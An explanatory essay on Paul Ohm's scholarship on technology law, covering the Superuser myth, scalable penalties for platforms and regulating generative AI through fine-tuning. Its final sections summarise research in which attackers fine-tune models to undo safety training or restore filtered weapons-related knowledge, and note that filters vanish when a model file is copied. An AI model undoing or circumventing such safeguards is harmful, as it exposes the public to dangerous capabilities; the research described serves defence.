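# Paul Ohm on regulating technology at scale and on technical knowledge in law

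## Who Paul Ohm is and why he wants lawyers to know technology

Paul Ohm is an American legal scholar at Georgetown University Law Center who writes about privacy, surveillance, computer crime and artificial intelligence. According to his faculty profile, he earned degrees in computer science and electrical engineering at Yale, and before law school he helped run the computer networks of Yale and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He began his legal career as a federal prosecutor in the Justice Department's computer-crime section and later advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, on privacy.

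Since the 2000s, Ohm has argued that lawyers and regulators govern digital systems badly when they do not understand them. He later argued that the law's response to a company should grow faster than the company does. The later argument depends on the earlier one, because judging how a service changes as it grows requires some idea of how it works.

The argument for technical knowledge in law is that any rule about technology rests on a belief about what the technology does, such as that deleting names makes a dataset anonymous or that a skilled hacker can get past any lock. People who write rules often hold such beliefs without checking them, and many of the beliefs are false. A rule based on a false belief guards against the wrong danger and may punish bystanders. So the people who write, enforce and interpret the rules need enough technical knowledge to check. This conclusion is the part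 most open to doubt, because legislatures also pass bad rules when a lobby wants them or voters are frightened. Technical people make mistakes about technology too, and Ohm's own articles contain evidence of this.

### Too much fear, then too little

In *The Myth of the Superuser*, Ohm (2008) challenged the idea of the Superuser, a figure he thought dominated debates about online crime. The Superuser is a computer user so powerful that technical barriers do not stop him and investigators cannot find him. Lawmakers who fear him write broad, vague prohibitions, which Ohm argued the authorities then use against ordinary people who have done little wrong. Ohm traced part of the fear to the "I LOVE YOU" virus. Onel de Guzman admitted creating it, but the Philippines had no criminal law against that kind of harm, so he went unpunished. Congress wrote broad laws to avoid a similar case in the United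 States.

In an April 2007 blog post, *The Myth of the Superuser, Part One*, Ohm cited a University of Washington study of lost personal records, which traced 60 per cent of reported incidents to mismanagement inside organisations and 31 per cent to hackers. Those figures count incidents, not people affected, so they don't show which cause did more harm. But they suggest that the fear of hackers was out of proportion, and that a legislature worried about personal records should have focused more on careless record-keepers.

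Ohm blamed computer experts as well as politicians. He argued that experts exaggerate the Superuser's power as readily as laypeople do, partly because they misapply the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's ideas about how software code constrains behaviour. He asked for better data on how probable online harms are, and for a presumption against new laws aimed at the Superuser. His argument complicates any simple call for expertise, because in this case the people with technical knowledge had failed to rank the risks.

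Two years later Ohm found lawmakers making the opposite mistake. His 2010 article *Broken Promises of Privacy* examined privacy laws that lift most of their restrictions once a company anonymizes its data by removing names and other identifiers. In 2006 Netflix had published the film ratings of nearly half a million subscribers without their names. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that anyone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings, and roughly when the subscriber gave them, could usually pick out that person's record. Ohm concluded that regulators should stop treating the removal of names as a guarantee of privacy and should ask who will get the data, how much of it there is and what motive anyone would have to misuse it.

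Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, used Ohm's earlier article to argue against alarm about re-identification. Dissent (2012), a privacy blogger, reposted part of his commentary under the title *Re-identification risks and myths, superusers and super stories*. Barth-Jones suggested that Ohm's caution about the "Superuser" also applies to the "data intruder". He has a point, because two gifted researchers' proof that the attack was possible is little evidence of how often anyone would attempt it. But the Netflix result was enough to refute a legal promise of anonymity, since such a promise depends on re-identification being impossible. How strict a replacement law should be depends on the probabilities Ohm had asked for in 2008.

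### The decisions that come before a model runs

Machine learning gives lawyers more room for such mistakes, because they can't see most of what matters. Machine learning programs improve at a task through experience, without a programmer spelling out each rule. *Machine Learning and Law*, an introduction for lawyers, explains that such a program can produce intelligent results without being intelligent, because it finds useful proxies in data. A spam filter, for example, picks up on words that tend to appear in fraudulent mail without understanding fraud.

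Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, set out for legal scholars how people build these programs. They count eight steps: problem definition, data collection, data cleaning, review of summary statistics, data partitioning, model selection, model training and model deployment. The first seven are the "playing with the data" of the title. The eighth yields the running model, which takes in a new case and returns a score or a decision. Legal scholars, they complained, had written almost entirely about the running model. (Ohm has since drawn up a four-stage account of how developers shape generative AI.)

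A bail model shows why the earlier steps matter. Suppose a county wants software to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The judge wants to know who will flee or commit a crime, but no database records that, so the developers use something they can count, such as missed court dates. That measure doesn't distinguish a defendant who missed a bus from one who left the state. The county's records also show outcomes only for people whom judges released, and nobody knows what the others would have done. If the developers use arrests as well, the data will partly reflect where the police patrolled. Someone cleaning the data then deletes files with no home address, which removes homeless defendants.

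A review of averages and ranges may expose such a gap, and McGill's *The data science process* treats this kind of exploratory look as the point where analysts detect mistakes. The developers next set aside some records for testing. If these come from the same county and years as the rest, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform after the police change their habits. The developers also have to choose between a short points table that a defence lawyer can challenge line by line and a more complex model that may predict better but that nobody can explain in court. In training, the software adjusts the model to reduce its errors, and somebody has to decide how many people wrongly jailed are as bad as one wrongly released.

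Deleting race from the data does not remove the problem of discrimination, because a model can learn a sensitive trait from features correlated with it. A postcode is often enough. Slides from NACDL (2021), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, call the belief that deletion works a fallacy. They also describe the threshold, the score above which software reports a match or a high risk, as a policy decision that trades one kind of error for another. The model's makers therefore settle questions of equal treatment and due process before it scores its first defendant, and they settle most of them without a lawyer. A court that examined only the finished software would find little evidence of those choices.

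Ohm returned to predictive models in June 2026 on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship they like. He discussed the work of Narayanan, by then at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who describe companies selling overhyped prediction tools to courts, employers and universities. The buyers are procurement staff without technical training at institutions short of money. Ohm's premise about false beliefs applies here too, with companies promoting those beliefs to sell their products.

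In the same review he applied his old suspicion of the Superuser to forecasts of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. He wrote that the burden of proof lies with people who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology; they might be right, "but I am not betting on it." But his 2008 method requires data on how often a harm occurs, and there are none for an event without precedent. Whoever carries the burden of proof then loses by default, so the outcome depends mostly on who has to carry it.

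### From objects to code

A regulator could once specialize in cars, medical devices or radios and leave computing to others. In *Regulating Software When Everything Has Software*, Ohm and Reid (2016) describe how that division broke down as manufacturers put software into everything, so agencies that used to regulate things now regulate code. They write that the agencies' jurisdictions begin to overlap and that previously unrelated goals, including privacy, safety, environmental protection and copyright enforcement, come into conflict.

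In 2015, for example, the US Copyright Office was considering whether car owners could lawfully bypass the digital locks on their vehicles' software. The Environmental Protection Agency objected because owners might use the freedom to defeat emission controls. Ohm and Reid expected such overlaps between agencies to cause turf wars and inconsistent rules, and they closed by weighing the benefits of a new agency with some central authority over software.

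### What agencies need to see

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), which Ohm co-wrote, sets out what an agency would need to inspect code and the companies behind it. The lightest method is to test a system from outside by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, which is often enough to detect discriminatory advertising. To find out how a system discriminates, officials need disclosure from the company. If programmers wrote the decision rules by hand, officials may want the source code. With machine learning, the code can be a distraction, and officials are more likely to want the training data, the weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets) and the records of models the company built and rejected.

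In the gravest cases, such as voting machines or power grids, Cohen and colleagues would let agencies demand full reproducibility. A company would have to preserve whatever it needs to repeat the training, or to get the same outputs again from the running model. These two options match the two halves of Lehr and Ohm's scheme, but here a regulator could demand either one. Cohen and colleagues concede that preserving so much would require a lot of storage, labour and processing power, and perhaps tools that do not exist yet.

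Companies can also cheat on tests. Uber used its data to recognise city transport officials who were ordering rides, and turned them away. The 2024 paper therefore proposes forbidding companies to evade or corrupt outside testing, and requiring them to design their systems to make such testing easier. It also calls for information that engineers would not find in the software: internal messages, the measures managers use to judge employees, and an "accountability graph", which maps how work passes between teams and whose decisions override whose.

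*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Ohm also co-wrote, points out that agencies still lack evidence reliable enough to win a civil trial. Because most cases settle, the outcome usually depends on whether the company thinks the agency could win. The paper proposes a bureau of interface design specialists, with no enforcement powers of its own, to help agencies draft subpoenas and judge whether a company could feasibly redesign its product.

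The 2024 paper proposes a central board that would develop methods and lend experts to existing agencies, which would remain responsible for their own subjects. This is a more modest response to the overlap Ohm and Reid described than creating a single software regulator. To train staff, Cohen and colleagues want the federal government to pay for new courses, scholarships and fellowships, perhaps as a public service programme on the scale of the New Deal. Auditors would learn to question complex data-driven systems, a skill not typically taught in university computer science courses, which concentrate on programming and optimisation. They would also study how digital systems affect society, learn to investigate why companies act as they do, and practise working with affected users and workers.

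### Whether technologists should lead

Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, objects that Washington already listens too much to technologists. Himself a computer scientist, he accepts that the government is short of technical staff, but his complaint is about who leads. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. His main example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide shared computing power for AI research. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although whether computing costs keep newcomers out of the field is largely an economic question. Their 104-page final report explained in detail how to run the service but had only two paragraphs on the problem it would solve.

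Mittelsteadt also claims that computing costs are mostly not a serious barrier. That is much more contestable than his point about the two paragraphs, which doesn't depend on it. His point about the paragraphs also fits what Ohm wrote about security experts in 2008, and Ohm's later co-authored work makes the same concession. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) warns that relying exclusively on technical expertise crowds out what affected people know. The objection still applies in part to the central board, because if one body writes the audit methods for every agency, its blind spots will turn up in every audit.

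Ohm wants ordinary lawyers to be fluent in technology. *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* (Bestavros, Dogan and colleagues, 2022), a report he co-wrote, suggests that law schools consider a "demystifying technology" course for every student. Agencies need staff with deeper expertise, whose work a fluent lawyer can question.

Programming is for legal scholars and for law students who choose to learn it. In *Computer Programming and the Law*, Ohm (2009) urged law professors to write software for their own research. The essay was also a working program, with 350 lines of Perl code, according to his post of the same title on CITP's technology-policy blog at Princeton. *That's a New One* (2009), a short post on the law blog *The Volokh Conspiracy*, doubted that programming offered anything that empirical legal studies did not already cover. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) took up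 Ohm's proposal from the computer science side, arguing that the text of a program and the text of a law work in nearly the same way.

Ohm has taught hundreds of Georgetown students with no programming experience to write programs in Python, and Fordham Law adopted the course he developed with the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle. Enrolment shows that law students want to learn programming, but it doesn't show whether lawyers who can program write better rules. Ohm's case for the course rests on his judgment that lawyers need the skill.

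### Technical staff in Washington in 2026

Congress once got this kind of knowledge from its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government ended it, according to Transformer's mid-2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to do the old office's work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing". Briefings from AI companies and fellowships funded by outside organisations fill much of the remaining gap. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a successor would need closer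 to $100 million.

The monitoring paper, published in January 2024, cited two federal teams of technologists, 18F and the US Digital Service, as models for the board it proposed. The Trump administration closed 18F in 2025 and made the Digital Service the base of its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. Cohen and colleagues, who had drawn on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspection powers for several of their proposals, write that the administration has also "essentially dismantled" that bureau.

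Recruitment was already hard. Federal hiring is slow, especially for technical specialists, and conflict-of-interest rules on investments differ between agencies, which makes it harder to keep technologists who work across several. As a shortcut, the government can borrow employees from companies without paying them, but this creates an obvious conflict of interest. In their paper on legitimacy, Cohen and colleagues propose ending these loans and barring senior and mid-level technologists who leave an agency from joining its technology vendors for two years. Such strict limits may deter some candidates. Cohen and colleagues respond that public-interest technology now attracts plenty of people and that the government can offer job security. But the government can offer that security only if Congress first restores the protections that the administration has removed from career staff in policy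 posts.

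## "Regulating at Scale": making the law's response grow faster than the company

Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, argued that the power and harm of some digital companies grow much faster than their size, so the law's response has to grow faster too. Most laws, he wrote, either treat every company alike or assume that a company twice as large is only twice as powerful and twice as harmful.

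Ohm's examples of the usual approach are penalties that multiply a fixed sum by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped or around $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent. These penalties are linear, because ten times as many victims means ten times the sum. Ohm claims that even linear penalties fall behind the harm as a company grows. This is a bolder claim than the easy criticism of a flat fine, which falls behind if harm grows with size at all.

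He gave three reasons, which the law professors McKenna and Hartzog quote at length in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (2026). One is moral. People may feel a stronger duty to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten users out of ten thousand, although the rate of injury is identical. But the larger platform has 100,000 times as many victims, so a linear penalty is already 100,000 times as high. The example is therefore an argument against a law based only on rates, but it is an argument against a linear penalty only if the millionth injury matters more than the first.

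Ohm also pointed out that a purely digital platform can expand anywhere the internet reaches without having to attend to local regulators. That is true of small websites too, so it better explains why online harm is hard to police than why harm grows faster than the company. His remaining reason is more promising: size brings power, particularly with artificial intelligence. A company with more data may be able to infer more about each person, in which case the harm to each victim can rise as the company grows.

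In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (Knight Institute, 2021), Ohm's Georgetown colleague Julie Cohen reports that he called this an "order of magnitude problem" and proposed a commensurate response to violations with such effects. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), which Ohm co-wrote, suggests stricter duties for companies that let users reach millions of others than for companies that cap the size of message groups.

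### How fast harm grows

Suppose, in an example that is not Ohm's, that harm grows as the number of users to the power 1.5. A company 1,000 times larger than a rival then does about 31,600 times the harm. If both companies injure the same share of their users, a fixed penalty per victim makes the larger company's total penalty only 1,000 times larger. The larger company therefore pays about 1/32 as much per unit of harm. To keep penalties proportional to harm, a penalty of $1,000 per victim at the smaller company would have to be about $31,600 per victim at the larger one.

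The result depends on the exponent:

| Exponent | Harm at 1,000 times the size | Harm growth divided by penalty growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 500 times | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 2 |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 times | 32 |
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 |

If the exponent is 1.1, a legislature could fix the problem by doubling the penalty for the largest companies. If it is below 1, linear penalties are already too harsh on those companies.

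The example also assumes that victims increase in proportion to users. If a larger platform injures a larger share of its users, a linear penalty, charged per victim, already grows faster than the number of users. It falls behind the harm only when each victim of the large company suffers more, or when the harm reaches people whom the law does not count as victims. For instance, a rumour that swings an election affects people who never opened an account.

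To estimate an exponent, researchers would measure the same harm at many companies of different sizes and plot harm against size on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line is the exponent. *Regulatory Functions from Cells to Society* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to companies, government agencies, Wikipedia and cities, but it measures how much they devote to regulating themselves, not the harm they do to others.

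Harm would be harder to measure. Few platforms have a billion users, and they differ from small ones in business model as well as size. Journalists and regulators also watch the largest platforms more closely, so they would find more harm there even if the true rate were the same. The exponent probably varies with the type of harm, too. Theft of card numbers hurts each cardholder separately, while the harm from a harassment campaign depends on how many users can reach the same target. Ohm's premise is plausible for some harms, but a legislature that wrote an exponent into a statute today would be guessing. In his work on the Superuser, he had asked lawmakers to get such data before they acted.

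The starting sum also matters. At $10,000 per wiretapped user, liability for a million users is $10 billion, and at $40,000 per child, liability for a million children is $40 billion. Regulators rarely collect close to that much. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, which is less than $60 per user. Cohen's Knight Institute essay puts the fine at about a month of Facebook's earnings. For the largest companies, the gap between harm and punishment may come more from how seldom anyone applies the statutory formulas in full than from the formulas themselves.

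### Four ways to tie the law to size

Per-victim and per-violation sums remain common. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, for example, sets damages of $500 for each unlawful call.

Another option is to base fines on annual revenue. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, so a company with ten times the revenue faces only ten times the maximum fine. The maximum is €20 million if that is higher than 4 per cent, so companies with less than €500 million in revenue can be fined a larger share of it than larger companies can. Facebook's $5 billion fine was about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, more than double the European percentage. A percentage cap can therefore prevent the large fines on giant companies that Ohm's argument would support.

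A size threshold imposes extra duties only on companies above a certain size. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The Act's drafters shared Ohm's premise. They wrote in the original proposal, quoted in *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021), that the risks of a platform used by a significant share of the population have "a disproportionately negative impact".

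The EU's AI Act bases its threshold on computing power instead of user numbers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The resulting duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers. The amount of computation used in training may be a poor guide to how many people use a model. Any threshold also adds duties only once, so a platform with two billion users has the same extra duties as one that has just crossed it.

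The law's response can grow faster than the company over the whole range of sizes only if its rate rises with size. Maryland's tax on digital advertising, enacted in 2021, has a rate that rises in steps from 2.5 to 10 per cent as a company's worldwide revenue grows. However, companies owe this tax whether or not they have broken a law, and they have fought it in court.

One remedy Cohen suggests is disgorgement, which makes companies hand over the profits of unlawful conduct. She writes that it could scale as ordinary fines rarely do, and she wants regulators to adjust the amount for order-of-magnitude effects. Without that adjustment, a company whose harm grows faster than its profit would still not pay for all the harm. To make the adjustment, regulators would again need to know how fast harm grows. Cohen also concedes that existing disgorgement powers tend to require a traceable economic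 injury, which many people with privacy complaints cannot show.

### Harm of a different kind

McKenna and Hartzog agree with Ohm about linear penalties but think that a better formula is only part of the answer. They distinguish two senses of scale. In "scale is more", the same kinds of effects grow with the activity, either in proportion or faster, as with the made-up company with an exponent of 1.5. In "scale is different", new kinds of effects appear once there is enough of the activity. Their example is herd immunity, which protects a population only after vaccination passes a certain rate, so reaching 80 per cent of that rate does not provide 80 per cent of herd immunity.

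The best example from automated systems in "Regulating at Scale" is hiring software, which the paper takes from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. An employer who turns people down for an irrelevant reason does limited harm, because the next employer will have different quirks. If most employers use the same software, one arbitrary rule shuts the same people out at all of them. Because the total number of rejections may not have changed, a penalty for each rejection would not reflect the difference, even if the penalty rose faster than the number of rejections.

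McKenna and Hartzog analyse facial recognition in the same way. A system that misidentifies people can lead to wrongful arrests, and wider use means more of them. But once enough places have cameras that recognise faces, everyone loses the ability to move about in public unrecognised, including people the software always identifies correctly. For example, facial recognition is turning doorbell cameras from devices for seeing who is at the door into ones that could help end anonymity on the street.

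Generative AI models also need scale to learn. Frontier models train on many trillions of tokens, which are small units of text or other data, and McKenna and Hartzog write that the patterns these models need do not emerge from even hundreds of millions. In US copyright cases, plaintiffs say that developers could have bought licences for the works they used. Whether a licensing market could work depends partly on how many licences a model needs, although McKenna and Hartzog add that this does not settle whether the copying was lawful. Large-scale data collection also lets companies make predictions about people who never supplied any data, and asking each contributor for consent does not protect those people.

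The distinction affects which remedies seem useful. A class action combines its members' injuries, so it addresses more of the same harm but can leave out people outside the class. For harms that appear only at scale, McKenna and Hartzog suggest court orders that change a company's conduct, and agencies that can make rules without proving injury to particular individuals. They also want lawmakers to review rules periodically, because growth sometimes reduces the need for law. For example, quiet electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, but people will probably stop relying on the sound as these cars become common. This point corrects Ohm's argument, which only calls for the law's response to increase.

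The two senses are often hard to tell apart. McKenna and Hartzog admit that the flood of online consent requests could fit either sense. Each request takes a little attention, and at some point the total burden outweighs the benefit of choosing. Constant surveillance can likewise be described as a new harm or as a vast amount of an old one. It is more practical to ask whether paying every recognised victim in full would leave a serious harm unrepaired. If it would, even a very large penalty won't compensate for that harm, though it might still deter it.

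Their approach also separates the size of an activity from the size of a company, so it can address harms that a rule aimed only at very large companies would miss. The hiring software, for example, could come from a modest-sized firm. Cohen observes that disinformation farms and small media companies cause effects at scale by using other companies' platforms, so these effects don't require a dominant company. Zale (2016), in *When Everything is Small*, raises a similar problem in the sharing economy, where many small actors can together reach a scale at which exempting them makes little sense.

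### Measuring size and avoiding the line

Goldman and Miers wrote their essay to oppose proposals that would limit Section 230 only for large services. Section 230 is the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what users post. The essay discloses that Miers worked at Google at the time. Goldman and Miers accept that harm may grow with size but doubt that lawmakers can define size sensibly.

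"Regulating at Scale" examines five measures of a company's size. Age is a poor guide because a new company spun off from an old one can be enormous. Staff numbers can be misleading because online services can add users without adding employees, and can outsource the work of reviewing posts. Market value moves with investors' expectations. Public companies publish audited revenue, but usually for the whole corporation, which makes a newspaper with a small comment section look like a large host of user comments. User numbers are closer to what Ohm cares about, but each company counts users in its own way and few publish audited figures.

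Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, is their hardest case because it had one of the world's most popular websites but only about 250 employees. Wikipedia came under the EU's law in 2023 because it exceeded the user threshold. That may be correct if the aim is to match the law to potential harm, since errors on Wikipedia reach a huge audience, but it looks perverse if the aim is to burden those who can afford it. Goldman and Miers suggest requiring a company to be large on several measures at once, averaging its user numbers over at least a year, and giving it time to comply after it crosses the threshold. These changes make the measurement problem look manageable.

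They also expect companies to dodge thresholds by splitting into subsidiaries or spreading a service over several web domains. If the split is real, a supporter of Ohm should welcome it, because with an exponent of 1.5, dividing a platform into ten equal and unconnected services would cut the total harm by about two-thirds. If the split exists only on paper, users can still reach each other, and the regulator should count the parts as one service. A more serious problem is that a small company might instead sell itself to a giant that already complies, in which case the rule would make the largest companies larger.

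Superlinear penalties have one advantage over thresholds that trigger new duties, because a company that obeys the law can grow without paying a penalty. In practice no very large company avoids every violation, so managers would still treat the penalties partly as a charge on growth. A duty can be worth its cost at a company with a billion users but not at one with a thousand, which counts against Goldman and Miers's argument that lawmakers should apply a good policy to companies of every size and drop a bad one. The difference is especially likely if harm grows with size, as they accept it may.

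A platform's benefits may also grow faster than its size. *Nature and Problems of Platforms* lists, as a typical feature of platforms, that users benefit more when more people are present. If benefits and harms grow at the same rate, a large platform is no worse on balance than a small one. This is a good argument against capping a platform's size, but a weaker one against penalties for breaking the law, since a hospital that saves thousands of lives is still liable for its negligence. McKenna and Hartzog add that the same effect makes a platform hard to leave, because nobody wants to move before their friends do. So part of what users gain from a platform's size also gives the company power over them.

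### The constitutional limit on large awards

American courts may strike down even a linear penalty when the total becomes large enough. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls. At $500 per call, the award came to roughly $925 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a total can violate the constitutional right to due process "in certain extreme circumstances", even if the sum for each violation is lawful. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider the amount. A later ruling avoided the issue, judging by the title of Klotz (2024), *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*.

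The case is awkward for Ohm because the linear formula seems to have produced too much punishment. A million unwanted calls cause about a million times as much annoyance as one. Congress set the sum per call partly to make it worthwhile for individuals to sue, and a class action multiplied it by 1.85 million. A law firm's summary, Olshan's *TCPA Judgment of $925 Million Reversed over Fairness Considerations*, quotes the court's concern that such totals can so far exceed the actual damage that they "come to resemble punitive damages".

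The ruling leaves some room for larger penalties. The judges stressed that such challenges would only rarely succeed, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. The case also concerned damages sought by private plaintiffs, whereas fines collected by the government are subject to a separate constitutional ban on excessive fines. The court objected to awards out of proportion to the damage, so a penalty that grew faster than a platform's user numbers would be easier to defend if the government could prove that the harm grew just as fast. That proof would require measurements that nobody has yet made.

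## Where in the making of an AI model the law should intervene

A company that is fined is left to work out how to change its product, but a judge who orders a particular change, such as stopping a chatbot from defaming someone, needs some idea of how engineers could make it and what it would cost. In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, Ohm (2024) tried to supply that knowledge for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. He divided development into stages, as "Playing with the Data" had done for predictive models, and advised lawmakers and judges to concentrate in most cases on fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after building it. He particularly wanted to correct the belief that changing a model's behaviour means rebuilding it at unacceptable expense.

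### The four stages

The first stage is pretraining, which produces a base model. Engineers run enormous amounts of text or images through a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, until it can produce fluent language or new pictures. GPT-4's base model could continue a piece of text but could not hold a conversation, and its output could include racist speech or instructions for making bioweapons. Ohm cited an estimate of roughly $5 million for the computing behind GPT-3 and a figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Because pretraining is so expensive, developers rarely repeat it and usually replace the model with a bigger one.

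Fine-tuning adjusts a base model's weights. According to *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, developers train pretrained models further because they can be difficult to use and can produce harmful text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning with feedback, people or another model judge the outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

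When Ohm wrote his essay, OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5. Ohm calculated that fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences of 100 tokens each would cost $8, which assumes a single pass through the data. OpenAI's example used three passes, which would cost $24. Training data can cost far more than the computing if experts have to write or label it, and Ohm thought this expense could sometimes rival the cost of pretraining.

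In-context learning means changing a model's output through the wording of a prompt. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" made models better at mathematical word problems. The weights stay the same, so "learning" is slightly misleading. The prompt also has a maximum length, which was 8,000 tokens for the standard GPT-4 of the time.

A filter is software around the model that blocks or rewrites what goes in or comes out. Ohm considered filters the most dependable tool for some narrow jobs, such as keeping one person's name out of every answer, although nicknames and descriptions can still get through. But a model is a file, and anyone who can copy it can run it without the filter.

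| Stage | When it happens | Who can do it | Cost in 2024 | Whether the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First, and seldom again | The richest companies and countries | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | Yes, in the model itself |
| Fine-tuning | After pretraining, as often as needed | Anyone with access to the model, data and some skill | From a few dollars to millions | Yes, in the model itself |
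| In-context learning | Whenever someone writes a prompt | Any user | Almost nothing | No, only for that session |
| Filtering | When a company puts the model into service | Whoever runs the system | Varies widely | For all users, while the filter stays in place |

### Why Ohm chose fine-tuning

If a regulator wanted a chatbot to be polite, engineers relying on pretraining would have to find and remove the rude passages in billions of texts. By the fine-tuning stage, the model already represents language in detail and only has to learn politeness, so a few thousand labelled examples may be enough. Ohm cited work by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, who reduced a model's undesirable answers with 80 handwritten pairs of questions and answers. If the first attempt at fine-tuning fails, engineers can test the model, adjust the examples and try again, whereas a failed attempt at pretraining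 wastes months of computing.

Ohm's example of a mistake in pretraining is C4, a dataset that Google made from an archive of web pages. Google wanted less offensive text, so it deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The stock-photo company Shutterstock had started the list to keep offensive suggestions out of its search box. This filter would keep an abusive page that avoided the listed words and delete a page of health advice that included the word "sex". The list also contained "gay sex", and the deleted pages disproportionately covered LGBTQ topics. A developer fine-tuning a model for a sexual health service would therefore start with one trained on less text about the subject. The example is good evidence against word lists, but little evidence of how a more careful filter would perform.

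Ohm also argues that courts and regulators usually act after a company has built its model. Pretraining is over by then, but fine-tuning is still possible, and a judge can order a narrow correction with less risk of altering everything else the model does. The argument is stronger for courts than for legislatures, which can set rules before pretraining starts. Ohm replied that statutes tend to require general qualities such as fairness, which give engineers no guidance for pretraining. But such requirements give no guidance for fine-tuning either.

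Ohm allowed exceptions. If a government objects to a model's overall cultural slant, developers may have to change the mix of languages in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning also cannot resolve a claim that training itself broke copyright or data-protection law, because the alleged violation has already happened. And if the law leaves pretraining mostly alone, it may entrench the few companies that can afford to pretrain models.

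### Whether to remove biased data

Lawyers who write about older AI systems often repeat the computing maxim "garbage in, garbage out" and recommend cleaning the training data. Ohm suspected that this advice might fail for generative models, and used discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar traits as his case study.

The research Ohm cited was mixed. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky found that a biased pretrained model can pass its bias on, but that developers can correct it fairly easily in fine-tuning with little loss of accuracy. Their experiments concerned image recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Sachin Kumar and colleagues, however, reported in a survey that language models do better on some standard tests of ability when developers deal with bias in pretraining. Ohm also cited research suggesting that biased data should stay in, because a model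 that has seen it gives fine-tuning a clearer target. In his introduction, he suggested that removing such data might be the "worst of all worlds", but he ended the case study more cautiously, writing that it was too early to say and that the best approach would probably combine both stages.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly a year later in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small language models on C4, the same filtered dataset, and added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. They raised the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25 per cent, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic, on prompts that include attacks on 13 demographic groups.

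| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The bad data made the untreated model worse and the treated models better, as Ohm's argument predicts. However, supervised fine-tuning gained very little. The largest improvements came from steering, which shifts the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights, so it is not fine-tuning. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Discrimination law covers more than toxic language, and a model can treat job applicants unfairly in polite sentences.

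### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The evidence on dangerous knowledge goes against Ohm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning biology that would help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents on the dangerous topics. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to check some of these and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

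The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back, as an attacker would, by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on questions about it. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Filtering did not lower general test scores, but such tests could easily miss a loss like C4's, which fell mainly on one community's pages. The stricter version of the filter discarded more than 8 per cent of all documents based on keywords alone.

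The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both did this and fine-tuned the model. The models were also small, and the study used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real weapons work.

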